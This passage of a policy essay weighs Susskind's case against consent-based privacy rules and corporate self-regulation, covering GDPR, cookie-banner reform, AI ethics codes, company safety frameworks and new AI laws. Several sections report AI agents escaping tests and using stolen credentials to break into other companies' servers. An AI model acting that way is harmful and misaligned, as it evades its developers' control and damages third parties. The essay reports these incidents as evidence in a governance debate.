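Susskind's alternative comes from older parts of the law. Parents owe duties to children who never signed anything. Doctors owe patients a duty of care, and bankers owe duties to customers, whatever their contracts say. In each case, he told Democracy Paradox, the law imposes obligations on one side because it has more power or knowledge. He thinks the law should treat technology companies the same way.

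The doctor is the most helpful comparison. Doctors need consent before they operate, but a patient who signs the form hasn't agreed to careless surgery. Alongside consent, the doctor has a duty that covers what the patient can't judge. (The banker is a weaker example, because much of what a bank owes its customers comes from contract.) A doctor is also supposed to want what's good for the patient, whereas a platform funded by advertising has reasons to keep people scrolling. A strict duty of loyalty would threaten that business, which could be the main objection to the duty or the main reason to impose it.

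Solove similarly argues that most agreement online is "murky consent" and should give companies only a limited licence. They would have to ask without manipulation, respect users' reasonable expectations, put users' interests ahead of their own and avoid unreasonable risks. This seems better than abolishing consent because people could still refuse, which Apple's users evidently value.

European law already works partly like this. Under the GDPR, consent is only one of six lawful grounds for using personal data. The others are a contract with the person, a legal obligation, someone's vital interests, a public task, and the company's "legitimate interests" where the person's interests don't outweigh them. Whichever ground a company relies on, it must collect no more than it needs for a stated purpose, keep the data secure and let people see what it holds. Nouwens and colleagues note that EU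 residents can't sign away their right to data protection.

Susskind's critique therefore fits American privacy law much better than it fits the GDPR as a whole. In Europe it applies most directly to cookie banners, which exist because a separate law, the ePrivacy Directive, requires consent for cookies that a site doesn't strictly need. But duties protect people only if someone enforces them, and the 11.8% figure suggests that hardly anyone did in 2019. The GDPR also lets companies use data without asking, on the ground of legitimate interests. If regulators are lax, people then have even less control than a bad banner would give them.

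### Attempts at reform

American scholars increasingly agree with Susskind about the problem. Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) under President Biden, argued with Samuel Levine and Stephanie Nguyen in the *Stanford Law Review* in 2025 that the agency should move beyond notice and consent. They called having to accept a company's terms or give up the service a "false choice". In his essay, a reply to theirs, Lemley argues that they don't go far enough. He thinks fictional agreement has damaged consumer contracts of every kind, not only in privacy, and he wants courts to stop enforcing it. Until they do, he wants the FTC to treat the worst terms as unfair practices. Whether it does depends on who runs the agency, and Khan had already left when the article came out.

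The European Commission has concentrated on cookie banners. Its Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU technology law proposed in November 2025, would let people refuse cookies with one click and stop a site from asking again for six months. Sites would also have to respect a preference set once in the browser, though media companies would be exempt. The European Parliament and the member states must agree to the package before it becomes law.

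The browser setting is an old idea. Engineers developed a standard called P3P, which let a browser read a site's privacy policy and compare it with the user's wishes, and Microsoft built it into its browsers. It never caught on, partly because website owners found it too complicated and partly, Nouwens and colleagues say, because no regulator pushed browser makers to use it. The Commission's proposal would add that regulatory pressure. It would fix much of what Nouwens and colleagues found wrong with banners, but it would not help a student who wanted the whole campus off TikTok.

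## Ethics codes and self-regulation, tested by companies' record

Susskind told Bristol Ideas that self-regulation is a nonstarter if it means "trust us and let us get on with it". Technology companies might still choose to behave well even if users can't protect themselves by refusing consent, and many have published codes of ethics or set up advisory councils. AI companies have also promised governments that they will test their systems for dangerous abilities.

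Susskind gave two reasons for doubting self-regulation. In a competitive market, optional good conduct almost always gives way to commercial interests, and companies that "mark their own homework" are unlikely to mark it harshly. Neither reason depends on anyone being wicked. Susskind said he didn't criticise Google for putting profit first, since it has duties to its shareholders and few outside rules to follow.

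These two reasons are predictions about what companies do, so they would fail if every company behaved perfectly, whereas the republican objection to relying on an owner's goodwill would still stand.

### The Oversight Board and Google's council

Facebook's Oversight Board, which began work in 2020, can order the company to restore or remove particular posts. Susskind calls it a positive step and notes that it has sometimes overturned Facebook's decisions. But he says it exists only because Mark Zuckerberg and Nick Clegg, then a senior executive, decided to have one, and that other platforms have chosen not to create anything like it.

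The Board's power is also narrow, since it can only advise on general policy. In January 2025 Meta, Facebook's parent company, ended its fact-checking programme in the United States and loosened its rules on hate speech. That April the Board complained that Meta had announced the changes "hastily", but it couldn't reverse them.

In March 2019 Google named eight outsiders to a council to advise it on the ethics of AI, and it cancelled the project little more than a week later. As Kelsey Piper reported in Vox's *Google cancels AI ethics board in response to outcry* (2019), thousands of employees had signed a petition against one member, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, largely because of her views on transgender people. Susskind told Bristol Ideas that several such panels had unravelled after turning out to be toothless and full of the industry's allies, but that doesn't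 describe this case very well.

Google's own staff brought the council down, which suggests that employees can restrain a company when users and governments don't. The episode still supports Susskind in one respect, because Google was free to create and abolish the council, and no law required it to find a replacement.

### Principles without penalties

Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) collected 84 sets of AI ethics principles from companies, governments and charities in *The global landscape of AI ethics guidelines*. Transparency, fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility and privacy each appeared in more than half, but no principle appeared in all of them. The documents also differed on what the principles meant and how to carry them out, so a company could promise fairness without ruling out anything it wanted to do.

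McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) tested whether a more detailed code changes people's decisions, in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* They gave 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers eleven short stories about dilemmas at work, and told some participants to consider the code of the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society for computing. This instruction made no observable difference to participants' answers.

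The dilemmas were imaginary, and some participants may already have agreed with the code. The experiment also tested a reminder, not a rule enforced by a penalty. The association can expel members, but people can write software without belonging to it.

People in the industry often point out that doctors and lawyers regulate themselves. Susskind, a barrister, calls the comparison misleading. Lawyers make up much of his regulator, but it can fine him or strike him off, and the government has some oversight of it. He said he would be delighted if technology companies were asking for that kind of self-regulation. He would put a professional duty of integrity on people who design algorithms that decide who gets a job, a mortgage or insurance, and on those who run the largest platforms. Such a duty would also cover technologies not yet invented, which a detailed rule might miss.

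The duty would be harder to apply in technology than in medicine. A patient usually knows who performed the operation, but hundreds of engineers may have worked on an algorithm, and the harmful decision may have been a manager's. The duty would probably work best for senior executives, who can't easily blame someone above them.

### What AI companies promised the White House

In 2023 the Biden administration obtained eight voluntary commitments on AI from 15 companies, and Apple joined them in 2024. The companies promised, among other things, to attack their own models to find flaws, protect the files that make up a trained model (its "weights"), and report what their models could and couldn't do.

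Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for evidence that the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every company separately. They agreed on about three-quarters of the answers, and the whole team settled the rest. OpenAI came first with 83% and Apple last with 13%. The average was a little over half. (Wang and colleagues give slightly different averages in different versions of the paper, from 52% to 54%.)

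All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which also advertises them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had arrangements for sharing non-public information with the government, and no company got the point for helping citizens understand AI. This roughly fits what Susskind told Bristol Ideas, that companies do as little as their commercial aims require.

But the scores measure only what companies disclosed. Eleven companies scored zero on protecting model weights, although companies that train expensive models have an obvious commercial reason to prevent theft and a decent reason to keep their security methods secret. Some high scores also mean little, because companies that made no audio or images got full marks for labelling AI-generated audio and images. The study also doesn't show what the companies would have done if they had promised nothing.

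### Frameworks and the promise to stop

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 20 companies promised to publish safety frameworks setting out which risks they would consider intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below the intolerable level. Eight of them had not published a framework when *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* came out in 2025.

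In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve published frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34% and Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. Although a new industry will naturally do badly against aviation's standards, most of these companies could improve a great deal without inventing anything, since one that copied its rivals' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%.

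Much of the trouble was in the wording, which made the promises difficult to break. Companies wrote that they "may consider" measures or would take them "as appropriate", including pauses in development, and often didn't say who would decide. The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which six countries and ten companies signed in November 2026, has the same weakness. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), signatories promise outside testing "where appropriate", and the agreement sets no deadlines or common limits on risk. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed it, but Google and Meta didn't.

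A promise to stop development probably puts an AI company at a greater disadvantage than any other promise it could make, because its rivals can carry on. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached a danger threshold. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do.

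A sensible argument for this is that if a careful company stops and a careless one doesn't, the careless one takes the lead. But anyone who defends the companies this way has accepted Susskind's claim about competition, because they concede that a company that keeps its promise will fall behind unless something binds its rivals too.

The Index also gave nine companies overall grades, based on the opinions of seven outside reviewers. Anthropic got a C+ and OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. OpenAI had slipped from a C+ in the edition Fortune (2025) covered the previous December, while Anthropic and Google DeepMind had kept their grades. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute has long campaigned on catastrophic risks from AI, and that several reviewers share its worries. Mistral replied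 that the method penalises companies that release their models openly, and that "a handful of companies deciding, behind closed doors" what is safe is itself a risk.

I put little weight on the difference between a C and a C+. The retreat from earlier pledges is better evidence, since Stelling and colleagues also found, in a separate study, that companies had weakened some commitments without clearly explaining why.

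### When OpenAI did stop

The best evidence against Susskind is OpenAI's response after a research model gained limited access to the internet. The company paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026. It reports in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it then removed live internet access from its most advanced training runs and built a central system that can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. It also introduced safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system's risks are acceptable.

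This was a real sacrifice in a fast-moving race, and OpenAI apparently made it without a regulator's order. A government agency probably would not have noticed the problem and stopped the work as quickly.

OpenAI also had selfish reasons. In July its agents had escaped from a test and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Another escape could have brought lawsuits and new laws. This is consistent with Susskind's view that companies behave well when it serves their interests.

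OpenAI also decided for itself when it was safe to resume after its September pause. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'*, describes a letter in which twenty House Democrats asked the company to maintain the pause until independent oversight existed. By OpenAI's account, the pause was over by the time the article appeared at the end of October.

### Who marks the homework?

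Anthropic lets outsiders check some of its work. In August 2026 it published a long report on the risks from its models, including the risk that AI could speed up AI research so much that safety work can't keep pace. Anthropic has a threshold meant to give early warning of this.

In *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Brinsa (2026) compares the public report with a private version that Anthropic showed to METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was making its research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, the central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but called it "plausible" that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a figure of 1.97.

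METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Five days later, in a filing for its stock market flotation, Anthropic said that it had now met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

Describing 1.97 as "not yet 2" isn't a lie, but another assessor might have described it differently. This looks like a mild case of the problem Susskind describes. We know about it, though, because Anthropic gave its private report to an outside reviewer and allowed METR to publish a criticism.

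Anthropic kept considerable control over that process. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic explained that the material could help other developers go faster, a concern that is reasonable but also commercially convenient. Anthropic also had the right to veto publication of an earlier review of another part of the August report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, say that Anthropic removed nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions.

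In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes that he was sceptical of these reports but changed his mind because Anthropic revealed a lot of alarming information that it didn't have to disclose. His praise depends on the presumption that Anthropic didn't silently leave out the worst, which outsiders can't be sure of without a right to inspect the company.

OpenAI's dispute with three of its safety researchers shows what happens when nobody outside a company judges its conduct. In October 2026 it dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said an investigation had found they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Korbak said he was told he was fired for how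 he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident, although talking to METR was his job. Balesni believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. Their letter says Balesni took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material.

The public can't tell who is right. Companies are entitled to protect secrets, and an employee can be sincere about safety and still mishandle them. But OpenAI itself investigated the complaint, judged it and imposed the penalty. If the researchers had belonged to a regulated profession, an independent body could have heard both sides, and they might have had a duty to the public to weigh against their duty to their employer. This seems to me a better argument for Susskind's professional model than the ones he gives, because it is about protecting conscientious people as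 well as punishing careless ones.

### Lessons from chemicals and nuclear power

Other industries have tried self-regulation for longer. The American chemical industry set up its Responsible Care programme in the late 1980s, a few years after a gas leak at Bhopal in India killed thousands. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, found that members of the programme reduced their pollution more slowly than non-members. They concluded that self-regulation is hard to maintain without explicit penalties, since companies can join to improve their reputation and then do little.

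The same programme seems to have done better on accidents. *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) estimated that it made accidents at members' plants about two-thirds less likely. This may be because an explosion damages the company's own factory, while pollution mostly harms other people.

American nuclear power is perhaps the most successful example of self-regulation. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, the companies that ran nuclear plants founded an institute to inspect one another's plants. *Hostages of Each Other* (Rees 1994) gives the institute much of the credit for later improvements in safety. As the title suggests, each company knew that one bad accident anywhere could ruin them all. A powerful government regulator also backed the institute.

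The threat of law does not fully explain these successes, and regular inspection seems to work better than occasional threats. Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied industrial plants in the United States that had promised to police their own compliance with air pollution law. Plants were more likely to keep the promise where regulators inspected heavily. They were less likely to keep it if they had promised under an explicit threat of punishment, perhaps because they only wanted to get out of trouble.

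This fits the record in AI fairly well. An agent that breaks out of a test embarrasses its developer and exposes it to lawsuits, and OpenAI stopped work over such a risk. A gradual decline in public debate does almost no harm to a platform, so there is much less reason to expect voluntary action on the harms to democracy that worry Susskind most. Law has probably influenced the frameworks too. The Future of Life Institute notes that five companies published or updated fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached in the US and EU.

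### The law on AI by December 2026

In 2023 Susskind told Democracy Paradox that he didn't want to slow AI down. He was excited about its benefits, and he worried more that ill-informed politicians would pass slow, politicised laws under the industry's influence. The year before, he had told Bristol Ideas that brakes might be necessary "just sometimes", before somebody unleashed an "earth-destroying technology". In March 2024 he discussed the subject on a podcast from the barristers' chambers 11KBW, whose blog, Panopticon, described his theme as the "pressing need for leaders to get to grips with" AI's effects on society. All these remarks predate the events of 2026, so they don't show what he thinks of them.

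The European Union has since gone furthest in replacing promises with law. Its AI Act puts duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose systemic risks. They can show compliance by signing a code of practice, which requires them to give the EU's AI Office a safety framework that meets set criteria. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine companies up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026). Susskind proposed a similar arrangement for social media, in which companies choose their methods and a regulator decides whether those methods are good enough.

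California has chosen a weaker version. Its law, SB 53, makes large AI developers publish a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million each time they violate it. Stelling and colleagues note that it's unclear what would count as a violation. The law also gives companies a reason to promise less, since a vague framework is harder to violate than a precise one. Transformer reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) that Congress had passed none of the three main federal proposals by early December.

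Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported in December that the Commission planned to use its new powers to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which had both disclosed that their agents had escaped from tests and hacked other systems. *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that some lawyers think the Act's research exemption covers such tests. If they are right, the Act leaves companies to set their own rules for testing unreleased models.
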